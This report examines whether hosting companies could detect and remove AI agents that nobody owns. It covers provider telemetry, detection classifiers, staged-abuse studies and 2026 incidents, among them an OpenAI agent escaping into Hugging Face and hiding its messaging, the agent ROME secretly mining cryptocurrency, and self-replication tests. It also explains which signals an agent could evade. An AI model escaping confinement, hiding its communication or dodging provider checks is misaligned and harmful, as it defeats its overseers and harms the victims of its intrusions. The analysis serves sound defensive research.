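# Would Cloud and Hosting Companies Notice and Remove AI Agents That Nobody Owns?

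## Hosting companies, abuse reports and AI agents without an owner

A hosting company rents out computers that are kept in data centres and always connected to the internet. Customers use them to run websites, shops, mail systems and research programs. Some customers, and some intruders who have broken into a customer's machine, use them to send spam, imitate banks or attack other networks. People affected can send a complaint, called an abuse report, to the provider's abuse desk, the staff and systems that deal with misuse of its servers. The desk can pass the complaint on to the customer, suspend the server or close the account.

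An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it run commands, open web pages, send messages or spend money, then look at the result and go on to the next step. It has to run somewhere, and a rented server is an obvious place. Nearly all agents work for somebody who can switch them off. If an agent didn't, hosting companies' abuse desks would probably have to find and stop it, using the procedure they already use for spammers and fake bank pages.

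### Kinds of hosting

A provider's control over a server depends on what it has rented out. On shared hosting, the cheapest kind, hundreds of websites may sit on one machine, and the provider runs the operating system. The customer gets only a folder and a control panel, while the provider can read every file and switch off one site without affecting the others. An agent could do little here, because providers usually stop programs that run for long on a shared machine.

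A virtual server is a slice of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. The customer chooses the operating system and holds the administrator's password. The provider runs the software underneath, so it can pause, copy or delete the virtual server, though it does not normally look inside. Small virtual servers cost a few dollars a month and can run almost anything, which makes them a likely place for an agent to run. With a dedicated server, the customer rents the whole physical machine. The provider controls the power and the network connection but usually has no software of its own running beneath the customer's.

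Large clouds such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out virtual machines by the second, along with storage, databases and many other services. It is normal for a customer's software to start fifty machines at midnight and delete them a few hours later without a person at either company doing anything. The provider controls the customer's account and can block one machine or the whole account.

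Large clouds and specialist firms rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. GPUs are also available on marketplaces where hardware owners rent their machines to strangers. On a marketplace, the company that takes the payment may not own the machine, and the machine's owner may not know who is using it.

Resellers add another layer to any of these. A reseller rents capacity from one provider and rents it out to its own customers, so the first provider's records show only the reseller. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026), a study of one Dutch hosting company's internal records, cites a measurement of the internet addresses that the blocklist publisher Spamhaus listed in 2016. Providers managed only 19.7% of those addresses directly. The other 80.3% were in blocks that a provider had passed on to someone else, and about half of those belonged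 to a client of a legitimate provider. The figures are ten years old and cover only addresses already caught doing something wrong, so they are no guide to hosting in general. But a complaint about a bad address will often reach a company that does not know who is using it.

### The reporter, the provider and the owner

*Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017), a survey of more than 50 studies, gives the standard description of how abuse complaints travel. Its model has seven actors, including organisations that compile lists of bad addresses and security firms that use those lists to protect their clients. Bijmans and colleagues reduce the model to three roles, which are enough here.

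The reporter notices the abuse and complains. This may be a bank whose customers have received fake login pages, a volunteer group that hunts scams, or a company whose firewall has logged an attack. The intermediary, which in hosting is the provider, has a business relationship with whoever is behind the abused machine. The resource owner is whoever owns the website or server, or in the survey's words, the "individual or entity responsible for the compromised resource".

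A complaint usually goes to the provider first, since the reporter seldom knows who the owner is and the provider has the billing address. The provider tells the owner, who cleans up the hacked site or turns off the faulty program. If the owner does nothing, the provider can suspend the site or try to fix it itself. Bijmans and colleagues list the full range of a provider's possible responses: ignore the report, notify the client and wait, help with the repair, suspend the server, or terminate the client. Very little of this is compulsory. Jhaveri and colleagues treat voluntary action as central to the whole system, because the internet has many owners in many countries and no one in charge.

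People can also report abuse to companies other than the hosting company. According to the survey, they go to the registrar, the company that sold the site's domain name, when criminals seem to have set up the site themselves. They go to the hosting company's bandwidth supplier when the hosting company is itself the problem, and to the household's internet provider when a home computer is infected.

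The scheme allows for bad owners. Jhaveri and colleagues mention owners who can't be reached, who lack the skill to fix anything, or who are committing the abuse themselves. The provider matters more in these cases because it can cut the owner off. But each of these owners is still a person or an organisation, so somebody fills the third role, even if badly.

When nobody owns an agent, there is nobody to repair the fault, explain what the server is for, or miss it if it goes offline. The provider may not realize this, because an agent with access to the account's mailbox can read the provider's notice and reply. Remedies that rely on an owner's cooperation fail, but the provider can still suspend the server without an owner's consent. Whether the agent is removed therefore depends on whether anyone complains and whether the provider is willing to do more than send a notice.

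### What makes an agent ownerless

An ownerless agent is an AI agent that keeps running on rented servers with no person or organisation that controls it and takes responsibility for it. An agent can end up ownerless in several ways, which leave different traces in a provider's records.

The most mundane case is abandonment. Somebody sets up an agent, pays with a card that is charged every month, and then loses interest, changes jobs or dies. A start-up might also fold without anyone closing its account. The customer's name is real and the payments go through, but letters to the customer reach no one. This requires no malice or great skill, and ordinary servers are forgotten in the same way.

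An agent might also escape from its developer. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026, from two things that have already happened: agents breaking into other people's systems and agents breaking out of their own confinement. The best-known case of 2026 was not a full escape. An OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and into Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, and a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs, according to the OECD's incident summary, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*. The agent had an owner throughout, since OpenAI was there to investigate and to publish a report on what went wrong. Full escape is still worth taking seriously, because AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according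 to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

An escaped agent would need a machine to run on. If it took over another customer's machine, there would be an owner with strong reason to act on a complaint. Abuse desks are familiar with hacked servers like this.

Otherwise the agent would need its own account, and the last route is an account in a false name. The name and address look ordinary but belong to no one, or to someone who has never heard of the server. The agent could have opened the account itself, or a person could have opened it and since abandoned it. If a criminal still controls the agent through the account, the agent is not ownerless in the sense used here, but the provider may be unable to tell the difference from its customer records. How hard such an account is to open depends on customer identification, the checks a provider makes on who its customers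 are.

Plenty of people will start an agent with vague instructions, give it a credit card and not look at it for a month. Such an agent can do as much damage as one with no owner. The only difference is that a notice from the provider reaches someone who can shut the agent down, and the provider often can't know whether such a person exists until it has written and waited. A careless owner can also abandon an agent without any visible event to mark the change.

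### Where the model runs

The agent's program is small. The model behind it can be enormous, and it need not be on the same machine.

An agent can run its model on rented GPUs if the model is open-weight, meaning anybody can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model with 122 billion parameters ran on two Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and one with 27 billion ran on a single older A100. To the host, this is an expensive machine doing heavy work. Once the weights are in place, the agent doesn't depend on any other company to run its model, so the host is the company that can shut it down.

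The other arrangement is to rent the cheapest virtual server available and send each question to a model company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own computers and returns the answer. The agent is then much harder for the host to pick out, because its server is nearly idle and exchanges small amounts of encrypted data with a well-known company, as thousands of ordinary business programs do. But the model company has a customer account, a payment record and the text of the agent's requests, and can cut the agent off without the host's help. The agent also cannot copy the model to another server. Air and colleagues note that models available only through a company's service cannot copy their own weights, which is why their tests of Claude and GPT models had those models install a copy of an open-weight model instead.

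Since 2023, researchers have measured how well AI agents can obtain servers and copy themselves onto them, mostly in simplified settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations with tasks such as passing identity checks at a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of those evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, the stage at which a hosting company would meet them as a customer, and weaker at installing themselves on a server and staying there. AISI thought success in real conditions was unlikely at that point and had no evidence of models trying it unprompted. Air and colleagues, at Palisade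 Research, then tested a complete sequence in which agents were told to hack a deliberately weak server, rather than rent one, and start a working copy of an open model on it. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, managed this in 2 of 36 attempts, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 29 of 36, excluding runs in which the model refused. In a separate run, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in turn, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had a single easy flaw and no defences. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report for Anthropic that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones can copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests, and they expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate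 Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman were concerned about cheap household devices such as television boxes, where there would be no hosting company to complain to. Renting a server under a real provider's checks and paying for it every month is a longer and duller task than any of these, and an agent that can copy itself may not be able to do it.

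### Three test cases

Three hypothetical agents without owners illustrate what abuse handling would do. Each could have arisen in any of the ways described above, and could either run its model on rented GPUs or call a model company's service.

The scanning agent probes other people's networks for weak spots and sends spam. The machines that receive its traffic log such activity automatically, so complaints don't require a human victim and can begin within hours.

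The fraud agent deceives people for money. It might run a shop that never ships anything, or write affectionate messages under an invented name. There may be nothing technically unusual about its server. The people who notice are those who lost money, often weeks later, and many will go to their bank or the police without learning which company hosted the site.

The quiet agent does lawful work, such as translating documents or fixing code for a fee. It pays its bills and draws no complaints, so nothing prompts a complaint-based system to review it. Of the three agents, it is also the one where it is least clear that a provider should act.

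## What a provider can see without opening a customer's server

A provider has to bill its customers, keep its machines running and stop one customer's traffic from crowding out another's. Each of these jobs produces records, called telemetry, that the provider can read without touching the files on anyone's server. Until somebody complains, telemetry is the only information a provider has for detecting an ownerless agent on its servers.

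Providers vary in how many records they keep. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud, documents its records in detail. A small host with a few hundred machines probably keeps far fewer, and may have nobody who reviews them.

### Account and payment records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) draws on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers to describe what providers know about their customers. An account includes the customer's name, billing address, card details, device type and language, and the times and internet addresses of logins. Customers can falsify much of this. They can hardly alter billing records, which cover the hardware they requested and the hours it ran, so a provider can be much surer of what it rented out than of who rented it.

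Providers keep customer records for as long as the law or their own business requires, which usually means years for invoices. By default, they also use these records to detect fraud, but they focus mostly on sign-up and the first payments. An abandoned agent whose card still works looks like a good customer, and the first sign of trouble may be an expired card.

### Management-interface logs

Cloud customers start, change and delete servers through a management interface, either on a web page or with commands sent by a program. AWS logs these requests in a service called CloudTrail. According to AWS, each entry records the requester, the service, the action, the settings and the result. Customers can search the past 90 days for free without setting anything up. They have to turn on longer storage, and have to turn on and pay for more detailed records, such as each time a program reads a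 stored file.

An agent that keeps renting servers leaves an entry for each one, so its growth is easy to see in these entries. An agent that stays on a single server may leave a few entries on its first day and none afterwards. The "requester" in an entry is a user name or an access key. If an agent uses its developer's key, its commands appear under the same name as the developer's.

AWS also sells a feature that looks for unusual bursts of commands, but customers have to switch it on. AWS recommends it partly because people often don't notice a misbehaving script until the monthly bill arrives. An ownerless agent could go unnoticed even then, because nobody reads its bill.

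### Traffic, DNS queries and ports

A flow record lists which two addresses communicated, when, how much data they sent and through which port, but not the content. A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular service on the receiving machine. Web traffic normally goes to port 443, mail between servers to port 25 and remote logins to port 22. A server that tries port 22 on ten thousand unrelated addresses in an hour is almost certainly scanning, and the provider can tell from flow records alone. Many providers also block outgoing traffic to port 25 on new accounts, because spammers used to rent servers to send spam.

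A server queries DNS, the internet's directory, to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. These queries show a provider the names of the companies and sites the server deals with, even when the traffic itself is encrypted.

AWS customers get flow and DNS logs only if they turn them on, as AWS's *SEC04-BP01 Configure service and application logging* advises. AWS can produce the data either way. Its monitoring product, GuardDuty, reads a separate copy of the flow records even if the customer has not set up logging, according to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*. It checks for contact with known malicious addresses and for unusual behaviour, extracts the fields it needs and discards the logs. GuardDuty runs only for customers who enable it, and AWS charges for it after a 30-day trial. It covers DNS queries only from servers that use AWS's own DNS resolver, which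 is the default.

GuardDuty is designed for customers who are victims of an intruder, so it sends its warnings to the customer's account. If that account belongs to the agent, nobody except perhaps the agent will see them.

AWS examines some traffic on its own initiative. In October 2024 it described an internal tool, Sonaris, that analyses potentially harmful traffic and automatically restricts anyone scanning for weaknesses to exploit. AWS was still adding to these defences in June 2025. They are designed to catch behaviour like the scanning agent's. But the fraud agent's shop and the quiet agent's translation work produce ordinary encrypted web traffic, and their flow records look like those of an honest shop and a translation business.

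### Processors, memory and power

A provider can measure each virtual server's workload from the hypervisor, the software that runs underneath it. AWS's *How do I send memory and disk metrics from my EC2 instances* explains that AWS reports processor use and network volume by default, but reports memory and disk use only if the customer installs a small program inside the server. The processor figure includes the hypervisor's own work, so it may differ from the percentage the server's operating system reports.

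Providers can read how busy a GPU and its memory are, and some do, mainly to keep their service running well. They also measure power, because they have to plan their electricity supply. Power readings show whether a machine is busy or idle and can hint at the kind of work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard, Campos and colleagues, 2026) summarises measurements in which training an AI model left about 3% of the equipment's power rating unused at its peaks, while inference (running a finished model to get answers) left about 21%. Providers' technical readings have no standard retention period. Heim and colleagues found only the general rule that providers keep records as long as regulation or business use requires.

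Google Cloud's VM Threat Detection service scans each virtual server's memory from the hypervisor when the server starts and every 30 minutes after that. It also scans copies of the server's disk at least once a day. It compares what it finds with the signatures of known cryptocurrency miners and other malicious software, and looks for tampering with the core of the operating system. The service was originally opt-in, but is now on automatically for customers who pay for the premium tier of Google's security product.

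Even with this much access, the scanner wouldn't pick out an ownerless agent, because it matches signatures of things known to be bad and an agent is built from widely used software. Google could add the signature of a popular open-weight model, but the scanner would then flag every customer who uses that model.

### What providers promise not to read

Scanning a server's memory goes beyond telemetry, and contracts limit what a provider may inspect. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* define customer content as the software, data, text and images that a customer places on AWS, and any results computed from them. On an agent's server, that covers the agent's program, its instructions, its notes on what it has done, and any model stored there. Names, email addresses and billing details are account information, which falls under a separate, looser policy.

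In its FAQs, AWS promises not to access content for any purpose without the customer's agreement. Its general privacy page makes an exception for access "as required to prevent fraud and abuse, or to comply with law", and refers to the customer agreement and the data-processing addendum for the terms. That exception would seem to cover a well-documented complaint about the fraud agent, but it is hard to see how it would cover the quiet agent.

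According to the same page, the hardware limits AWS too. AWS says that on its current servers, no person or system has a way to log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. AWS could stop a suspicious server without being able to find out what it was doing at the time. Google's scanner shows that other large clouds have chosen differently, so whether a provider can look inside a customer's server varies.

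Heim and colleagues describe a similar norm across the industry that providers leave customer data alone unless they must access it to keep their machines working or to comply with the law. EU law also bars governments from giving hosts a general duty to monitor what customers store.

Confidential computing hides more from the provider. The processor encrypts a server's memory with keys that the provider doesn't hold, so even the hypervisor can't read it. Banks and hospitals buy this so that they don't have to trust the cloud company's staff. Google's scanner cannot read such servers. The provider can still see account records, traffic records and processor load.

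The same technology could also let a provider learn what software a customer's server is running. A confidential server can produce a signed statement identifying that software, which the customer can show to the provider without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues suggest using this to prove, for example, that a developer did or did not train on a certain dataset, though in 2024 nobody had fully tested the idea in commercial use. A provider could require such a statement from customers renting expensive machines, but it would identify only the program, not who, if anyone, was responsible for it.

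### Telling one kind of work from another

Researchers have tried for years to infer what a server is doing from telemetry alone. Cryptocurrency mining was an early target because intruders who get into a cloud account often start dozens of machines to mine cryptocurrency. *RADS* (2018), an anomaly detector for cloud data centres, looks for the heavy processor use of mining and the heavy network traffic of flooding attacks. A known difficulty with such detectors is that legitimate customers also have periods of heavy use.

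*CryptoCatch* (2026) does much better by using a second test. It first classifies network flows by their timing and size, with an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines the share of mining caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) It then tries to contact the suspected mining pool, the server that hands out work to miners, using the miners' protocol. This brought false positives below 5%, compared with an industry average of around 30%. The method works because miners must connect to a pool and the pool will respond. A provider has nothing similar to contact to learn whether an agent has an owner.

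More recent work concerns AI training, because governments may want to know who is training large models. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. They doubted that this result would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few types of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be far too high if every error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

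*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a wider range of conditions, with 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre hardware. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, detecting 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which the operator had disguised the training in a way new to the classifier.

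Others have measured the electricity directly, which makes sense if the operator of the hardware might falsify its own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 such chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also needs a genuine recording of the permitted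 work, and cloud customers don't usually declare what they are going to run.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect AI training from the power draw of a whole building. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. On simulated data, the only kind used in the test, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

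These results are good, but most of them don't help a provider find an ownerless agent. An agent that runs its own model is doing inference, like any company with a chatbot, so even a perfect training detector would group it with ordinary customers. Size doesn't help identify it either. Heim and colleagues could ignore nearly all customers because a training run at the reporting threshold they discuss, 10^26 operations, needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, and few customers rent on that scale. In Air and colleagues' self-copying experiments, the models ran on one or two chips.

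### A small server that calls a model company

A provider can measure even less in the cheaper arrangement, where the agent sends its questions to a model company. The server is nearly idle, and the provider sees only a modest amount of encrypted traffic and the model company's name in DNS queries. A customer-service tool, a program that summarises a firm's invoices and a student's homework project all produce much the same record.

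Encrypted traffic can still reveal which agent or model is in use, because the size and timing of packets, the small units in which data travels, form patterns that software can learn. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, which recognises agents from their encrypted exchanges with users. AgentPrint identified the agent behind the traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers agents that employees run without their employer's approval. The 2026 paper also cites a benchmark that identified the model behind a service with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, an average over all the models tested.

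So a host could plausibly learn to tell that an agent is running, but how reliably it could do this across a whole cloud is unknown. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) points out that earlier research on recognising websites from encrypted traffic found that laboratory results may not hold under real network conditions. AgentPrint also used traffic between a user and an agent, whereas a host would mostly see traffic between the agent and a model company. Researchers in this field treat traffic analysis as an attack on privacy, since the same patterns can reveal what people are asking about. A provider that used it on every customer would be getting close to reading the content it has promised to leave alone.

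If the technique worked perfectly, the host would have a list of servers that run agents, and nearly all of those agents would have owners.

### Why ownership leaves no trace

None of the records described so far has a field for whether anyone is responsible for the agent. The name on an account is evidence only that someone entered it. A successful payment is evidence that the card works, and a log entry shows that a command came with a valid key. If an agent's owner dies, the traffic, processor load and invoices continue as before.

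A provider might look for signs of human attention, such as logins to the web console, a changed address or a question to the support desk, but neither their presence nor their absence shows much. Many healthy servers run for a year without anybody logging in, and customers pay for automation so that they don't have to. An agent with the account's password can also log in, change the address and write to support. Whether the agent still has an owner depends on whether a start-up has folded, an employee has left or a name was false, and a provider learns those facts from company registers, identity checks or a conversation with the customer.

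### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a provider had a detector for ownerless agents and ran it on 1,000,000 servers, 100 of which hosted such agents. The detector would catch 99% of those 100 and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest.

The detector finds 99 of the 100 ownerless agents. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 servers, or about 1,000. Only about 9% of the provider's roughly 1,100 alarms are correct. Most are false, even though the detector rarely makes a mistake on any one server, because other servers outnumber ownerless agents by almost 10,000 to one, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

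The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and much less on the share of agents caught. Every row of the table assumes the same million servers and 100 agents. The last row uses the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for training, to indicate what a good classifier achieves today on an easier question.

| Share of agents caught | Other servers wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
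|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | about 100 | 33% |
| 98.9% (Rahman and Tajdari) | 3.06% | 99 | about 30,600 | 0.3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests, about 97% of their classifier's alarms were right, which was possible because 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. A far smaller share of its alarms would be right where training was rare. They expect a provider to set the threshold high to avoid flagging legitimate customers, and so to miss more training runs.

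Somebody also has to check each alarm, because the telemetry that triggered it can't show whether it is correct. The provider's terms discourage it from looking inside the server, so it would have to write to the customers. In the first example, about 1,000 people with lawful, paid-up servers would be asked to prove that they exist, and an ownerless agent might send a satisfactory reply.

A provider could raise the share of correct alarms by narrowing the search first. If it could confine the search to 20,000 servers that run agents, and all 100 ownerless ones were among them, the same detector would raise about 119 alarms and 83% would be right. But a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is much harder to reach in that group. The provider would already have used most of the differences between agents and other software, such as web shops and databases, to choose those servers. The detector would then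 have to tell owned agents from ownerless ones, and telemetry provides almost no information about whether an agent has an owner.

Detecting what a server does is more promising than detecting who is behind it. A provider looking for scanning doesn't need to know whether the scanner has an owner, because a server that probes thousands of strangers' machines is a problem either way. This would help with the scanning agent and possibly with a fraud agent whose site copies a known bank, but not with the quiet agent, which does nothing that such a detector could look for.

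## Whether providers notice misuse before anyone complains

A provider may have records that would reveal a scanner or a fake bank page but never look at them. The simplest way to test whether a provider notices misuse is to rent an account, misuse it and see what the provider does. Two groups of researchers did this in the early 2010s, and hardly any provider reacted. The AI agent incidents of 2026 are more recent evidence about who notices misuse first, but they are less controlled because nobody designed them as tests.

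### Staged attacks on shared hosting

For *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites*, Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon (2013) opened five accounts under their own names with each of 22 shared hosting companies, and staged a different attack on each of the five. Twelve of the companies were among the most popular in the world and ten were regional. Together they covered countries including the United States, Algeria, Russia and Indonesia.

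Four of the accounts held a copy of an online shop. On one, a script stole a list of invented credit card numbers every hour. On another, a script installed a remote-control program and added malicious code to the shop's home page. A third received a copy of a Bank of America login page, which simulated victims filled in four times an hour. On the fourth, a program posing as part of the operating system tried every hour to contact a control server, as software on a hijacked machine does. The fifth account held a plain web page and two well-known malicious files, which 25 of 43 and 36 of 42 antivirus programs recognised. Canali and colleagues had checked beforehand that these attacks were easy to catch. Free tools would have detected or blocked four of them, and a single firewall rule would have stopped the program that called the control server.

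The attacks ran for 25 days, and 21 of the 22 companies sent no warning. The other company wrote after 17 days, naming one of the two malicious files and threatening to suspend the account unless the customer replied within 24 hours. It didn't mention the second file, which was in the same folder, so the researchers concluded that a virus scanner had sent the message and no person had looked.

Providers blocked misuse more often than they noticed it. Eighteen stopped the disguised program from reaching its control server, either with a firewall or by disabling the function that launched it. None of the 18 told the customer, although something on the customer's website had tried to connect to an outside server every hour for weeks. Such a block applies to everyone on the machine, so it can work without the provider learning which customer triggered it. It would limit the damage a scanning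 agent could do from a shared host but leave the agent running.

The researchers also paid for six monitoring services from security companies, at up to $30 a month each. One service listed a malicious file as suspicious on a page that the customer had to log in to see, but sent no email. In another test, it detected the infected home page a day after the researchers had reported the page to public blocklists. The company was a partner of one of those blocklists, so its only clear success probably resulted from the researchers' report.

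In a survey that Canali and colleagues cite, the security firm Commtouch and the anti-malware group StopBadware asked 600 owners of hacked websites how they had learned of the hack. Of these, 49% had learned from a browser warning, 10% from a security organisation and 7% from their hosting company. The owners volunteered to answer, so the percentages are rough.

### The same idea on cloud servers

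In 2012 *botCloud*, a study by BAE Systems' security consultancy Stratsec, ran a similar test on general-purpose clouds. Stratsec subscribed to five common providers, rented up to ten virtual machines at each and aimed them at its own target machines, some outside the cloud, some in the same cloud as the attackers and some in a different one. Over 21 days the rented machines scanned ports, guessed passwords, flooded a web server with traffic, sent well-known malware and tried standard attacks on websites. Stratsec kept parts of the attack going for nearly 48 hours, in case a longer or heavier attack drew a response. An ordinary intrusion detector with default settings watched the targets to check that the attacks were detectable.

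None of the five providers cut a connection, slowed traffic, sent a warning or suspended an account, though one blocked a few ports by default. In the first experiment, the machines at one provider used less than 20% of their processor capacity on average, so processor readings alone would not have revealed the misuse.

Two other security researchers, Ragan and Salazar, built a network of cloud machines and used some of them to mine cryptocurrency. A few of those mining programs ran for two weeks without any provider discovering them, according to a second-hand account from TD Web Services.

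In the Canali and Stratsec experiments, the researchers attacked only their own systems, so no stranger could complain. Canali and colleagues also kept search engines away from their shops. The experiments are therefore a fair test of what providers notice unprompted, but a poor guide to how long real abuse survives, because real victims complain. When Canali and colleagues began sending complaints, half the companies never replied. The attacks were also small, and a provider that ignores ten machines scanning one target might still react to a server that probes a million strangers.

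Canali and colleagues did not put all the blame on the hosts, because customers often had not paid for monitoring.

### Newer defences without a newer test

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on today's clouds, and the defences have changed a good deal. AWS now automatically restricts servers that its Sonaris tool detects scanning for weaknesses, and Google scans the memory of some customers' servers for mining software. While Canali and colleagues were finishing their work, one host, Antagonist, announced free automatic scanning and repair of its customers' websites. The figure of 21 out of 22 is therefore not a reliable estimate of hosting companies' failure rate in 2026.

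But the evidence for the newer systems comes from the companies that run them. AWS can count the scanning it stopped but not the misuse it missed, which an outside team could at least estimate with a few rented accounts. Small hosts publish even less. Some may have bought good detection since 2013, and others may still run a virus scanner less than once a month.

### Mining during training, and a hobby network

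Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that an agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer without being told to do either. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were still training it at the time. A managed firewall, which filters traffic on a customer's behalf, alerted the team running the training, who then tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training. Axios doesn't report how long the mining had gone on. Mining is about the easiest misuse to recognise, and the alert went straight to people who knew what the machines were supposed to be doing.

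The DN42 case involved a rented cloud account and an ordinary operator. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of it. DN42 is a hobbyist network on which volunteers practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026 a new account there introduced itself as a friendly AI agent and asked the administrators to register it, because its user wanted an index of the network. So the volunteers knew from the start that it was an agent. They closed the request and worried in their chat channel that the index would mean scanning everyone's machines. Later some of them amused themselves at the agent's expense.

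Meanwhile the agent was renting servers from AWS. The operator stopped it after about 24 hours, and the bill came to $6,531.30.

Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, went through Lan Tian's account of the incident and found that credit card charges had alerted the operator. "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high and much charges on card," the operator wrote. Kelly's reconstruction mentions AWS only after that point, when, according to the operator, it reduced the bill to $1,894. Nothing in it suggests that AWS warned the operator, slowed the agent down or suspended the account while the charges were building up.

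That is not very surprising, because from AWS's side a customer with a valid key was buying a lot of servers, and selling servers is AWS's business. The operator blamed the agent for repeatedly deploying the same template, which duplicated the servers and everything attached to them each time. The operator could have set a budget alert, but Kelly found no record of whether one existed. An alert might have come late anyway, because AWS updates its budget figures at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS also lets customers set limits in advance that refuse new servers.

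### OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented of the 2026 cases. Four companies were in a position to notice it: OpenAI, which ran the agents; Hugging Face, which the agents broke into; Modal, whose customer's program they used as a base; and a company where they stored files.

OpenAI had several early signals, according to the technical report it published in August. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool flagged port sweeps inside the research network. Responders traced them to a test of the models' hacking skills, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July another alert came after the agents overloaded an internal service and it collapsed. Responders shut the service down after finding that the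 agents had taken control of it. This wiped the agents' message board, which the responders did not know existed, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

The port-sweep alert was correct, but a person explained the activity away because scanning is normal in a hacking test, even though that person had far better information than any hosting company would. A provider that sees a customer scanning has the same difficulty, because the customer may be a security firm that scans as part of its work.

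The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, and Hugging Face was the first to notice. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts security records and separates real warnings from daily noise. Several signals together pointed to a break-in. The company removed the intruder and reported it to law enforcement. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the alerting had not worked well enough that weekend.

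OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. The day before, an alert had flagged odd behaviour in OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that the FBI had heard about the break-in before OpenAI noticed anything.

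Modal rents out computing power, so its role was closest to that of an ordinary host. One of its customers ran a program that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. In its statement, Modal stresses that its platform was not compromised and that the agents' code stayed inside the customer's container, but it does not claim to have noticed the activity on its own. Its technology chief confirmed the customer's involvement on 28 July, according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026), about two weeks after the attack ended.

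By then Hugging Face had logs from the base, which it had retrieved while fighting the intrusion. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). There is no public sign that the host, Modal, examined the machine before Hugging Face did. In Modal's defence, the customer's program existed to run strangers' code, so very little would look wrong from outside the container.

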